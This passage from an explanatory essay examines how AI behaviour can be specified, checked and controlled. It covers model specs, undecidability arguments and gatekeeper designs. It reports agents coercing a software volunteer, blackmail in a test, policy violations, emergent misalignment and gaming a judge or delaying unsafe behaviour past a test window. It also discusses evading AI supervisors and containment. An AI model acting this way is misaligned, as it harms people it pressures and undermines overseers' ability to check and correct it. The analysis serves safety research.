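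The next addition to the specification might be a memory limit. It would have ruled out a crash that testers found in lean-zip. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* attributes the crash to a "missing specification". The testers made a 156-byte archive with a header stating that it held several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) of data. Lean-zip's unverified archive reader tried to allocate that much memory and crashed. The ordinary unzip program first checks the stated figure against the size of the file. But a small archive can have an accurate header and still expand into an enormous amount of data, and a memory limit does not specify whether the program should refuse it, stop halfway or ask the user.

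Engineers can fill each of these gaps once they notice it. Compression has a published standard, decades of use and a fairly short list of things that matter. De Moura also points out that, as a shortcut, engineers can write a slow program that is obviously right, use it as the specification, and prove that the fast program always gives the same result.

### Tidying a company's files

Nobody has a slow but obviously right program for most of what people ask an agent to do. For example, a company might ask an agent to tidy its shared files without losing anything that anyone needs. A new employee would understand this request at once, but nobody has such a program for it.

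Formally, let *F* be the set of files before the agent starts and *F*′ the set afterwards. "Losing nothing" might mean that the contents of every file in *F* appear in some file in *F*′. An agent meets this requirement if it does nothing, or if it gives every file a random name and puts them all in one folder. The company might therefore also require the folders to be "tidy", defined as having no duplicates and no more than 50 items in a folder. An agent could meet both requirements and still delete the second copy of a price list, which breaks a spreadsheet that was linked to it, and move the salary records to a folder that all the staff can open.

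| Word | A definition a computer could check | A case it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "tidy" | No duplicates, and at most 50 items in a folder | The agent splits up 80 drawings of one machine, which engineers use together |
| "losing" | The contents no longer exist on any company disk | The file exists, but the accountant can't open it any more |
| "anyone" | Everybody on the current payroll | A former employee asks for her pension records |
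| "needs" | Somebody has opened the file in the past two years | Nobody opens the insurance policy until there is a fire |

"Needs" is the hardest of these words to define exactly, because what people need depends on events that have not happened yet and on the purposes of people the agent has never met. Extending the two years to ten would save the insurance policy, but also a lot of rubbish. Some researchers hope to define harm using a mathematical model of the world, which in this case would have to include next year's fire.

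The company can write an exact rule if it asks for less. "Never permanently delete a file" is easy to state and to check by computer. It prevents one serious kind of loss, but it doesn't express what the company meant by tidying.

What an instruction leaves out can also matter a great deal. *What Did the Agent Actually Do? (2026)* presents tests made by deleting key conditions from descriptions of software tasks. In one example, the missing condition is how to score unanswered questions. An agent could score them the wrong way without breaking any written rule, and this could reverse the ranking of the AI models being compared.

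### What AI companies write down instead

The developers of today's leading models describe the behaviour they want in ordinary language. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a long public document of principles, defaults and worked examples, in which OpenAI acknowledged that its models did not yet fully reflect the document. Its "chain of command" ranks OpenAI's own limits above a developer's wishes, and a developer's wishes above a user's. For a vague request like the tidying one, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that an agent should fill in the details itself while carefully controlling side effects in the real world, but "carefully" and "side effects" are about as hard to define as "needs".

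Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly favours good judgement over clear rules and decision procedures. Anthropic wants its model Claude to find the best action where rules "might fail to anticipate" a situation, and compares it to an experienced professional who doesn't need a checklist. It keeps a few "hard constraints" on things Claude should never do. Anthropic concedes that rules make behaviour more predictable and easier to test, so relying on judgement makes Claude's behaviour harder to verify. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) had objected to an earlier constitution on these grounds, arguing that if the AI itself decides how to balance conflicting principles, the company has not specified what it should do. Zvi, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, imagines a rock with "DO THE RIGHT THING" written on it, and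 says that anyone who understood well enough what that meant would need neither other rules nor the rock. A constitution that relies on judgement leaves most of the specification to Claude's understanding.

Researchers can search these texts for contradictions. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) searched the Model Spec of August 2026. They split it into 405 rules, each with a condition under which it applies and a behaviour it requires. Checking every pair would have taken over 80,000 comparisons, so they grouped related rules of equal authority and had Claude Opus 5 search each group five times. To report a contradiction, the model had to describe a situation in which both rules apply and no response satisfies both, and explain why nothing else in the document resolves the conflict. It reported 13, and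 human reviewers confirmed five. The researchers also tried two separate set-ups in which they simply asked a model to find contradictions in the whole document, and the reviewers rejected all 25 candidates.

One of the five reported contradictions concerns a developer who wants the sentence "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" translated for a program to read. One rule requires the translation without comment, and another requires the model to point out false premises. Another contradiction arises where a local law requires the model to leave something out and forbids it to mention the omission, while the Model Spec requires it to mention the omission. A third, which looks doubtful, involves a parent who has put a child at risk and writes, "Tell me I'm not a bad mom." One rule says the model *may* be polite to avoid making certain worries worse, and another forbids flattery. A model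 that declines to flatter breaks neither rule, because the first only gives permission. The researchers define a contradiction as a case where no response satisfies both rules, so this is hardly one.

Four or five contradictions among 405 rules is not many, and OpenAI's developers responded positively to the report. The search covered only pairs of rules with equal authority, so there may be others.

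Vagueness seems to be a much bigger problem than contradiction. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adapted 56 rules from an earlier version of Claude's constitution and had five AI models judge whether responses in real conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, including one that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85 per cent. The researchers also gave GPT-4 control of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let people come to harm. After hearing of an epidemic and a lockdown outside, GPT-4 shut the doors on a couple who wanted to go to the lobby.

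He and colleagues borrowed two methods that lawyers have used for centuries to deal with vague texts. Rewriting the rules reduced disagreement among the judges. Telling the judges how to read the rules, for instance narrowly or according to their purpose, also reduced it for most rules. But judges can agree on a bad reading. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation (2026)* recommends using judges from several companies, because models from one family share biases and their agreement does not show that a text is clear.

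In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps on a larger scale. They paired values from a list of 3,307 and had models write requests that put the two values in conflict. One request was for a paragraph promising a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve its IT costs. Twelve leading models answered more than 300,000 such requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. In over 70,000 cases, the answers diverged widely across most of the models.

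The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. In a random sample of the requests, all five broke it on 1.1 per cent. Where the five models disagreed strongly, the figure was 5.1 per cent. When answers vary, at least one should comply, so a failure by all five suggests that the document may be at fault. The three AI judges often disagreed too, with a kappa of 0.42 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). These requests were meant to be difficult, so the percentages don't describe everyday use. As Xie and colleagues object, models can also disagree because their makers trained them differently, or agree on an answer despite a real contradiction.

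A rule can also be clear and wrong. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025) used 2,360 prompts to test whether 16 models followed their makers' published principles. Most models scored badly on OpenAI's rule about preventing imminent harm, which asks for a disclaimer and generic advice. Several had explained how to perform CPR on somebody whose heart had stopped, which the judges correctly marked as a violation of the rule as worded. The rule itself contains a specification error, and training a model to score better on it could make the model less likely to save a life.

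In OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used 596 prompts to test how well the company's models comply with 225 clauses of its Model Spec. Compliance rose from 72 per cent for GPT-4o to 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87 per cent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. The prompts are simple everyday requests, without tricks or long agentic tasks, and Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. They also gave the AI grader a short note with each prompt explaining what compliance meant in that case. They found that these notes made the grading more accurate, although in theory the Model Spec alone should be enough.

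### From ordinary words to formal rules

If ordinary language is too vague to prove anything about, an AI model might translate it into something more exact. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38 studies of how to specify, check and enforce safe behaviour in agents, and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, models translated descriptions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems that defines each action by its conditions and effects. The translations were usually well formed, but only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent had the right meaning.

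That combination is dangerous because a computer immediately rejects a malformed rule but accepts a well-formed rule with the wrong meaning, and a proof can then certify that the agent obeys it. The evidence is thin, though. The survey rates the certainty of seven of its nine main claims as "Very Low", since each depends on one or two studies in a narrow field, and newer models may well do better. Tolmach and Klaus report similar gaps elsewhere. Lean's checks for form passed 89.5 per cent of one agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics, but only 60.5 per cent were faithful. When models described real systems in TLA+, another formal language, they scored nearly 100 per cent on syntax but about 46 per cent on matching the code. When asked to describe one program, Claude essentially reproduced the specification from a well-known paper, which had little to do with the program.

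Some of what goes missing is hard to express formally. Xie and colleagues argue that documents like the Model Spec depend on defaults, exceptions and the differences between "may", "should" and "must", which formal languages tend to lose. Suppose an agent *should* ask before moving somebody's files. Translating this rule as "must ask" would stop the agent from rescuing files from a failing disk while their owner is asleep, and "may ask" would let it move files without ever asking.

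Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent that gets credit for finished proofs also has a reason to choose the weaker translation, because a weaker statement is easier to prove. Somebody therefore has to compare the formal version with what people meant, and people may disagree about what that was. De Moura observes that the specification of a voting system or a medical device encodes values as well as logic. A formal, public specification lets people see which values somebody chose, but they still have to argue about whether those were the right ones.

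### Intentions nobody wrote down

A learned system may not need a complete specification. Given the tidying instruction, a current model may well suggest keeping the tax records and asking before it deletes anything, although neither is in the instruction. People have written a lot about offices, taxes and what annoys colleagues, and a model trained on that writing can learn requirements that its users never state.

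Matthew Barnett argued in a 2023 LessWrong post that GPT-4's ability to judge outcomes undermined an older case for pessimism. Writers at MIRI had often used simple tasks to show how hard it is to state what people value. In one of Nate Soares's examples, an enchanted broom has to fill a cauldron, and its score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise. Flooding the workshop doesn't lower the score, so the broom keeps pouring in water to make it more certain that the cauldron is full. A better score would need a penalty for the flood, another for injuring somebody, and so on with no obvious end. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4, if asked, could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people. In effect, people had a function they could query for human judgements of value, and they had obtained it without listing every penalty. He did not claim that this made AI safe, or that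 MIRI had expected advanced AI to misunderstand people.

Yudkowsky and others at MIRI replied that they had always expected a capable AI to know what people want, and thought the hard part was getting it to act accordingly. In their view, the broom's problem was not a mistaken belief. A con artist, for example, understands what people value and uses that against them. They added that even for a small task, it is hard to rank outcomes so that a system trying as hard as it can to reach the top one will finish the job without doing serious damage.

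These positions are largely compatible, because Barnett's point is about whether people can obtain a usable specification and MIRI's reply is mostly about whether the system will follow it. Barnett seems right that a model's judgement is a far better specification than any list of penalties, but it isn't exact, as the disagreements among AI judges show. An agent rewarded in training for pleasing such a judge may also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, just as the compiler's authors exploited its test suite.

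To find out whether a model misunderstands a value or merely fails to act on it, researchers could ask it whether an action is acceptable, then give it a task in which it could take that action. If the model says the action is acceptable and takes it, it has misunderstood the value. If it says the action is unacceptable but takes it anyway, it understood the value well enough, and a better description would not help.

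The self-judged scores in *SpecEval* come close to this test. Ahmed and colleagues had one model from each company answer the prompts and then judge its own answers against that company's principles. Anthropic's model passed 82 per cent of its own answers, OpenAI's 76 per cent and Google's 64 per cent. Not all of this gap between a model's answers and its own judgements shows a model ignoring something it understood, because some of the verdicts reflect badly worded rules, like the one about imminent harm, and judging a finished answer is easier than writing one. *Mind the Gap (2026)* examines how the size of such a gap can also depend on how researchers ask.

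Evidence from agents at work is more worrying. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* reports tests of 16 models in scenarios involving conduct that their makers' usage policies prohibit. Every model did something prohibited, at rates from 2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79 per cent for Grok 4.3, and nine did so in most runs. Anthropic (2026) reports that after a volunteer on a software project rejected an autonomous agent's code, the agent published an attack on him to make him change his mind. A model able to write such an attack could almost certainly have said, if asked, that people disapprove of coercion. But neither case includes that question, so neither completes the test.

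The most informative cases would be those where an agent has to give up something, such as a finished task or a higher score, to do the right thing, and has no sign that anyone is watching. If models' conduct in those cases improves along with their judgement as they become more capable, that would support the hope that systems can learn unwritten intentions and act on them. If models get better at recognising bad conduct but engage in it just as often, MIRI's reply looks right. OpenAI's compliance figures can't be used to tell which is happening, because they come from easy requests in which a model has little to gain by breaking a rule.

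## Do undecidability theorems rule out perfect control?

Yampolskiy and other pessimists argue that perfect control is impossible, not just unachieved so far. They cite results that began with Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can answer certain questions about every program. People accept the theorems but disagree about how relevant they are to building one particular agent.

### From halting to addition

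Some programs stop, such as one that counts down from ten, and others run forever, such as one that searches for the largest whole number. The halting problem is to find a single method that determines, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Running a program and waiting can't establish that it will never stop, because a program that has run for a year might still stop tomorrow.

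In Turing's proof, we assume that such a method, H, exists. We then write a program D that takes the text of another program and uses H to predict whether that program stops when its input is its own text. D does the opposite of the prediction: it runs forever if H answers "stops", and stops if H answers "runs forever". When D is given its own text, H's answer about D is therefore wrong, so H fails for at least one program. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, compare D to an author who checks a library catalogue to see whether her book will have a sequel, and then makes sure that the catalogue is wrong.

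In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. He proved that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no single method can tell, for every program, whether it behaves that way. Rice's theorem covers only behaviour. A computer can easily check how long a program's text is, or whether the text contains the word "delete".

Even addition is undecidable in this sense. Let T be any program, with its input built in, and suppose somebody wants to know whether T ever stops. Write a second program that takes two whole numbers, *a* and *b*, and does the following:

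1. It runs T for *a* steps.
2. If T has stopped by then, it returns *a* + *b* − 1.
3. Otherwise it returns *a* + *b*.

If T never stops, this program always adds correctly. If T stops at step 5,000, the program gets 4,999 + 1 right but returns 5,000 for 5,000 + 1, and it is wrong for every larger *a*. If we had a method for telling whether any given program adds correctly, we could write this program for any T, apply the method, and learn whether T stops. No method can do that for every T, so no method can check every program for correct addition.

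Yet people verify adding programs all the time. A program that just returns *a* + *b* is plainly correct if the machine can store numbers of any size. "Undecidable" applies only to a question about a whole class of programs. For any one program, the answer is either yes or no, and somebody may well find a proof.

### From addition to superintelligence

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) replaced the wrong sum with harm to people. They assumed the best case for control, in which people have already written a perfectly reliable control strategy in a programming language. They considered a program that runs T and then carries out an instruction called HarmHumans(). This program harms people exactly when T stops, so a method that could always tell whether a given program would do harm on a given input would solve the halting problem.

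That part of the argument is sound. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that such a machine must be able to run any program, and that its language includes HarmHumans(). They concluded that nobody can compute a strategy that stops the machine when it would do harm and allows it to act otherwise. But a machine can be able to run any program without running every program it is given and acting on the results. They quote Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber is "in effect a universal machine". Such a person could work through any T by hand, but we can't infer from this whether they would hurt anyone.

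A machine can also be universal in its calculations and limited in its actions. Take a simple interpreter that can run any computation, but can affect the world only by printing text on a screen. No method can tell, for every program somebody might give it, whether it will ever print a particular word. It is nonetheless easy to prove that it will never open a valve. (Text can do harm too, so this is no recipe for a safe superintelligence.)

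Alfonseca and colleagues considered whether people could use only the kinds of program they can verify. They rejected this, arguing that formal verification works only for highly restricted classes of programs, such as those for train scheduling, whereas a superintelligence would be written in a language that can express any computation and would take the state of the world as its input. The point about languages is weak, because the seL4 team wrote their kernel in C, a general-purpose language, and could still prove things about it, since they were verifying one program they had designed. The point about the world is better, but it concerns how hard the world is to model, which is a separate problem from undecidability.

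Alfonseca and colleagues use the busy beaver as an illustration, which is the machine that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all simple Turing machines with a given number of internal states. Identifying it requires working out which of the machines stop. In 2016, they reported that researchers believed about 40 five-state machines would run forever but could not prove it. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining case with a proof checked by the proof assistant Rocq. There are now proofs covering all of the roughly 17 trillion five-state machines, although the general question of whether a machine stops remains undecidable.

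Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues go further in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), stating that perfect alignment of AI agents is mathematically unattainable. They combine the halting problem with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. They set out their premises more openly in an earlier version, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025). They argue that any artificial general intelligence must be computationally universal and that whatever people use to control it is a further system with the same limits, so no finite stack of controls can guarantee alignment. But Gödel's theorem doesn't show that the safety of any particular agent is among the truths a given system can't prove.

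Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues argued in 2025 that if misalignment is inevitable, people should manage it by building agents with deliberately different aims, such as getting the best outcomes, following rules or seeking the truth, so that no single agent can dominate. They also argued that the chance of every agent turning harmful at once falls exponentially as the number of agents grows. If ten agents each have an independent one-in-ten chance of turning harmful, the chance that all of them do is one in ten billion. But the chance that at least one does is about 65 per cent, so the proposal depends on the others being able to stop it in time. It is also doubtful that the agents would fail independently, because models trained on similar data tend to share faults.

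Their experiment does not test whether the other agents could prevent harm, because it measured opinions and tone and no agent had to prevent anything. They staged ten debates on ethical topics such as euthanasia, first among commercial models and then among open ones, and analysed 1,029 comments. The open models' comments formed more than 12 clusters of meaning, against at most five for the commercial models, and the researchers took this variety as a sign of resilience. However, one human provocateur had challenged the commercial models, while two AI models instructed to be subversive had challenged the open ones, so the difference may be partly due to the provocateurs. ScienceBlog's *Why Perfect AI Alignment Is Mathematically Impossible* points out that the idea remains untested for AI that controls infrastructure or makes medical decisions.

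### Systems that rewrite themselves

Proofs about a fixed program may be of little use if the program keeps changing. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) applies Rice's theorem to this case in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. If a procedure for updating programs turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, then under some further technical conditions no method can determine, for every program, whether the next update will leave its safety unchanged. Gumbau Mezquita infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

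The theorem does not show that perfect control is impossible. It rules out a method that works for every starting program, but a builder needs a proof about only one. For example, a translation program might learn a new word every day and always cut its answer to 100 characters before showing it. Its behaviour never stops changing, but if the daily update cannot alter the cutting step, a short proof shows that no future version will give a longer answer. Gumbau Mezquita grants that the theorem may not apply if people restrict the system to a fixed set of permitted changes, though the system then loses some of its capacity to improve.

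Gumbau Mezquita also argues that having one AI supervise another is futile. A supervisor weaker than the agent has blind spots that the agent could exploit, while one as capable as the agent needs a supervisor of its own, and so on. This worry is serious if the supervisor has to judge the agent by watching it, but much less serious if the agent has to supply a proof. Rocq's checker is a far simpler program than Claude, yet it could check the 180 million lines of proof that Claude wrote, because following a proof is much easier than finding one. A proof by induction can also cover infinitely many inputs in a few lines, so a verifier can finish without sampling the agent's behaviour, which Gumbau Mezquita assumes is impossible.

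Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's, is a more awkward obstacle to self-improvement. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* describes an AI that must design a more powerful successor but takes only actions it can prove to have good consequences. To approve the successor in advance, the AI would have to trust everything the successor will ever prove. But a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove that its own proofs are reliable, let alone those of a stronger system. Without that blanket guarantee, the AI could still check the successor's proofs one at a time, or prove something narrower about it, like the limit of 100 characters.

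Haider concludes that complete control of a superintelligence is impossible, where complete control means being able both to predict all of an AI's actions and to ensure that it meets its safety requirements in every scenario. These are different demands. A programmer who writes a strong chess program can't predict its moves, because if she could, she would play as well as it does, but she can prove that every move will be legal. Behavioural control requires only the second demand, so unpredictability alone does not rule it out. Haider recommends putting resources into detecting and limiting harm instead of pursuing perfect containment. That may well be right, but the case for it does not depend on the theorems.

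### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

Of these papers, *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) is the most careful about what the theorems leave possible. In its set-up, an AI assistant submits programs, and a gatekeeper must decide from the code whether each may run. One rule is that a program must never open the safe, where "opening the safe" stands for any forbidden action. The gatekeeper's rulebook can have any finite length, but every approval must rest on evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

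Anyone can confirm a breach of this rule by watching until the safe opens. But no rulebook lets the gatekeeper approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook misses. The program searches for evidence that would get it approved under that rulebook, and opens the safe if it finds any. If the rulebook never lets an unsafe program through, no such evidence exists, so the gatekeeper can never approve the program, even though it will search forever without opening the safe.

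Less contrived programs can also be hard to certify. Goldbach's conjecture, which was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote, is that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. A short program can check each of these numbers in turn and open the safe if it finds a counterexample. To certify that the program never opens the safe, somebody would have to prove the conjecture.

Other rules are harder to check, such as that a program's published output must not depend on a secret, or that the program must eventually answer every request. No rulebook lets the gatekeeper confirm every case of compliance with these rules, and none lets it confirm every breach. A request that has gone unanswered for a year may still be answered tomorrow, and an answer today doesn't show that the next request will get one. Pérez-Acle therefore advises people who need a guarantee to phrase a requirement,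 where they can, as something the program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts, because a finite record can show whether it did so.

In the example of the safe, a gatekeeper who refuses every program she can't certify will never admit an unsafe one, however cunning its author, as long as her rulebook and its trusted base are sound. Her only mistakes will be to turn away harmless programs, possibly including the Goldbach program. Linux does much the same with small programs that users want to run inside its kernel, admitting only those that a verifier can prove safe. In Pérez-Acle's terms, the gatekeeper needs a checkable list that includes every program she is obliged to admit and none that she must refuse. Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether such a list exists, which depends on what people need the programs to do.

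The same answer applies to Alfonseca and colleagues. Their definition of containment requires a strategy to stop the machine when there is reason to predict harm and to let it act otherwise. Without the second requirement, containment is trivially possible, because people can leave the machine switched off. The interesting strategies block some harmless actions but not all of them, and the theorem doesn't establish how much useful work would be lost by using one.

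Pérez-Acle also tested how often ordinary programs cause difficulty, using 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an eight-step run missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe ones and a 32-step run missed 0.2 per cent. A 128-step run caught every unsafe program in the sample. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". Random programs are a poor guide to the code that agents write, which has a purpose and may have to get past a check. An agent that knew the test lasted 128 steps could delay unsafe behaviour until step 129, but the delay would not help if the gatekeeper required a proof of safety.

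### Building from proved parts

Melo and colleagues accept Rice's theorem and argue that, since no general method can check whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, people should build AIs that are aligned by design. A builder would start with a finite set of components proved to have the desired property and combine them only by operations proved to preserve it. There are infinitely many such combinations, and all of them have the property.

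They also propose a simpler design that works for any model that always halts. A separate program, the judge, checks each input and the model's output and returns true if the output is acceptable. If the judge returns false, the system replaces the output with a harmless one that the judge accepts. Nobody then needs to prove anything about the model except that it halts.

The construction requires someone to write the judge, which means solving the specification problem, and Melo and colleagues openly set that problem aside. It also requires an acceptable replacement for every output. A chatbot can decline to answer, but a self-driving car in the fast lane of a motorway may have no harmless default. Finally, the judge checks one output at a time. If a shop's refund agent may pay up to £100 without approval, a judge that enforces this limit will allow fifty payments of £99 to the same customer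 unless its input includes the payment history.

Combining proved parts has a similar difficulty. If two programs each halt, running one after the other will halt too, but two harmless components can do harm together. One might retrieve a customer's address for the staff and another might post text on the company's website. Each could be acceptable alone, but connecting them could publish the address. Melo and colleagues require operations that preserve the desired property, but beyond halting they illustrate this only with simple cases, such as forcing a model's confidence score to lie between 0 and 1.

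They also overstate what halting achieves when they write that a system's other properties become decidable if people can be sure it halts. The adding program is a counterexample. It always halts, after *a* steps of T and a little arithmetic, but there is still no general method for deciding whether such programs add correctly. The claim holds only if the inputs also have a limited size, so that there are finitely many to check. The design with a judge avoids this problem because it checks each output as it arises and never has to consider all the inputs at once.

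To make agents halt, Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the system into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They also suggest giving the agent a goal in which the penalty for continuing eventually exceeds any possible reward. A counter outside the agent's reach guarantees that the agent stops. The penalty only gives the agent a reason to stop, so it guarantees nothing unless someone can show that the agent pursues that goal.

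### Networks, loops and memory

How closely a real AI system meets the conditions of these theorems depends on which part of it one considers. The network inside a language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic each time it runs, and its input has a maximum length. A model that reads up to 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. This number is finite, so in principle somebody could run the network on every input and check each result. Rice's theorem does not rule out such a check, but it would take far too much computation to carry out.

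An agent runs the network repeatedly, writes files and reads them back later, and uses tools, including ones that run code. If its storage had no limit, the agent could carry out any computation, with the network as the control unit of a Turing machine and the files as its memory. An ordinary request, such as "Run this script, and when it has finished, delete the old backups," can then reproduce the construction of Alfonseca and colleagues. Whether the agent ever deletes the backups depends on whether the script stops, and no method can determine this for every script.

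The company can still ensure that the backups survive by not giving the agent permission to delete them. Nobody then has to know whether the script stops. The restriction also blocks some deletions that would have been fine, a drawback it shares with the gatekeeper's refusal of the Goldbach program. Some researchers hope to get more from this approach by having agents write their plans in restricted languages that a computer can check.

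Real computers have limited memory, so every question about them is decidable in principle. A machine with *m* bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states, so a deterministic program that runs for that many steps without breaking a rule has begun to repeat itself and will never break one. Running a program for that long is impractical, because even a kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states. Pérez-Acle shows, under a standard assumption about how efficiently one program can simulate another, that a checker that is always right will need on the order of 2ᵐ steps for some programs. It must also have more memory than the programs it checks, give or take a constant.

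A time limit helps in a similar way. If an agent may run for only an hour, whether a given run breaks a rule in that time is decidable, because someone can run it in a sealed test environment for an hour and check. For some programs, no checker that is always right can be much faster. But the limit has to cover everything the agent starts, because an agent that can schedule a job on another server or launch a copy of itself can have effects long after its hour is up.

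### Training does not look for proofs

The argument against the pessimists so far is that builders don't need to judge every possible program, because they can pick one that comes with a proof. Pessimists can reply that nobody makes a capable AI this way. Developers choose an architecture and data, and training then adjusts billions of parameters to improve a score. If two networks score equally well, nothing in ordinary training favours the one whose safety somebody could prove.

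A programmer usually has some idea of why her program works, and a formal proof spells out that idea. In binary search, the idea is that the value, if it is in the list, always lies between *low* and *high*. No developer has a comparable idea of why a large network gives the answers it does. The undecidability theorems are about deciding whether an arbitrary program is safe, which fits a company examining a network it has just trained better than a programmer checking her own code. Training may also make bad behaviour rare but not impossible, and Wolf and colleagues argued in 2023 that if a language model has any chance of producing an undesired behaviour, a suitable prompt can make that behaviour likely.

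The modest form of this reply succeeds. It shows that escaping Rice's theorem takes deliberate effort, which today's developers mostly don't make. But it doesn't restore the claim of impossibility, because developers could change how they train networks. They could build a limit into the architecture, as Melo and colleagues do with the confidence score, or reject any network for which they can't prove some chosen property. A trained network can also write an ordinary program together with its proof, as Claude has done, and people can then rely on the program without trusting the network. This works for a compression library, but it helps much less with deciding which customers deserve a refund, because people then want to use the network's own judgement, and nobody has a proof about that.

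## How does a trained neural network differ from a written program?

When a shop lets a neural network judge its refund requests, it relies on a calculation that nobody wrote. A network consists of layers of arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, the parameters, then adds up the results and passes them to the next layer. People write the code that does this arithmetic, and it is fairly short. The network's behaviour depends on the values of its billions of parameters, which start out random. A training program feeds the network an example and calculates the loss, *L*, which is larger the further the output is from the desired one. It then changes every parameter *w* slightly, in the direction that reduces the loss:

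new *w* = *w* − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss rises as *w* increases, and η sets the size of the step. After training on trillions of words, the network may write well and answer some questions about tax law, but nobody has decided what any particular parameter is for.

| | Java's binary search | A network that judges refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the behaviour | 17 lines that a programmer wrote | Billions of parameters fitted to data |
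| Location of a fault | The line that computes the middle | Usually many parameters at once, for reasons somewhere in the data |
| Reach of a repair | That line and whatever depends on it | Possibly any behaviour, since further training moves most of the parameters |
| Meaning of the parts | *low* and *high* mark the ends of the remaining section | People have worked out the meaning of only some parts |
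| Effect of a small error | One wrong character can stop the program working | One slightly wrong parameter rarely makes a visible difference |

Some people argue that learned systems are harder to control than programs because their faults are difficult to find and repair, while others argue that learned systems are easier to control because they tolerate small errors well.

### Looking for the fault

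Boyd Kane's 2025 essay *Why your boss isn't worried about AI* lists five beliefs that hold for ordinary software but fail for AI: mistakes in the code cause faults, careful reading of the code will find those mistakes, a fixed bug stays fixed, the same input always gives the same result, and developers can build to a specification agreed beforehand. Someone who holds these beliefs will assume that an AI's makers can patch it if it goes wrong.

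Kane traces most bad behaviour in AI to the training data, which nobody has read. One popular dataset, FineWeb, has about 11.25 trillion words. At 250 words a minute, reading it would take more than 85,000 years.

The contrast is too sharp in places, as Kane acknowledges in some caveats. Fixed bugs do come back in ordinary software, so careful engineers keep a test for each one. A network also gives the same output for identical input, unless its makers add randomness, as most do. The main difficulty is that tiny changes to the input, such as an added question mark, can change the answer. A programmer can say exactly when the bug in binary search occurs, but nobody can be nearly as exact about which prompts lead a chatbot to give bad advice. After retraining the chatbot, its makers know only that it now does well on the prompts they tried.

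The cause of a fault can be hard to find even in a much smaller body of data. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) examined supervised fine-tuning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from example answers, often written by another model (the "teacher"). They studied three habits of a version of Google's Gemini: expressing negative emotion, getting confused about the date, and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test. Deleting the examples that show the habit is the obvious repair, but it often works badly, whereas deleting a faulty line from a program at least guarantees that the line will never run again. For the date confusion and the blackmail, they found small sets of prompts where having a different teacher write the answers removed the habit, but deleting the prompts altogether did not. They still don't know which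 examples, or which features of the examples, pass the habits on.

One LessWrong user went much further, arguing from the way developers train networks that no AI built by current methods can be aligned. The user argued that nobody gets provably correct software by writing code without much concern for correctness and then trying to make it correct, so people have to aim for correctness from the start. Training, by contrast, measures how often a network is right on the test data, not whether it must be right on all possible data.

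The premise is no longer true as stated, since Claude has proved security properties of open-source libraries that people probably wrote without a formal proof in mind. The argument would be better if it relied on the fact that nobody knows why a large network gives the answers it does, instead of on the order in which people do the work. The conclusion also goes too far. One forum reply suggested that alignment means only that the AI "empirically doesn't kill us", and a network could meet that standard even if nobody could prove it.

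### A narrow lesson that spread

Changing how a program checks passwords won't change how it spells customers' names unless the two tasks share some code. A network's behaviours are not separate in this way. For example, in 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to answer programming requests with code that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, a result they called emergent misalignment.

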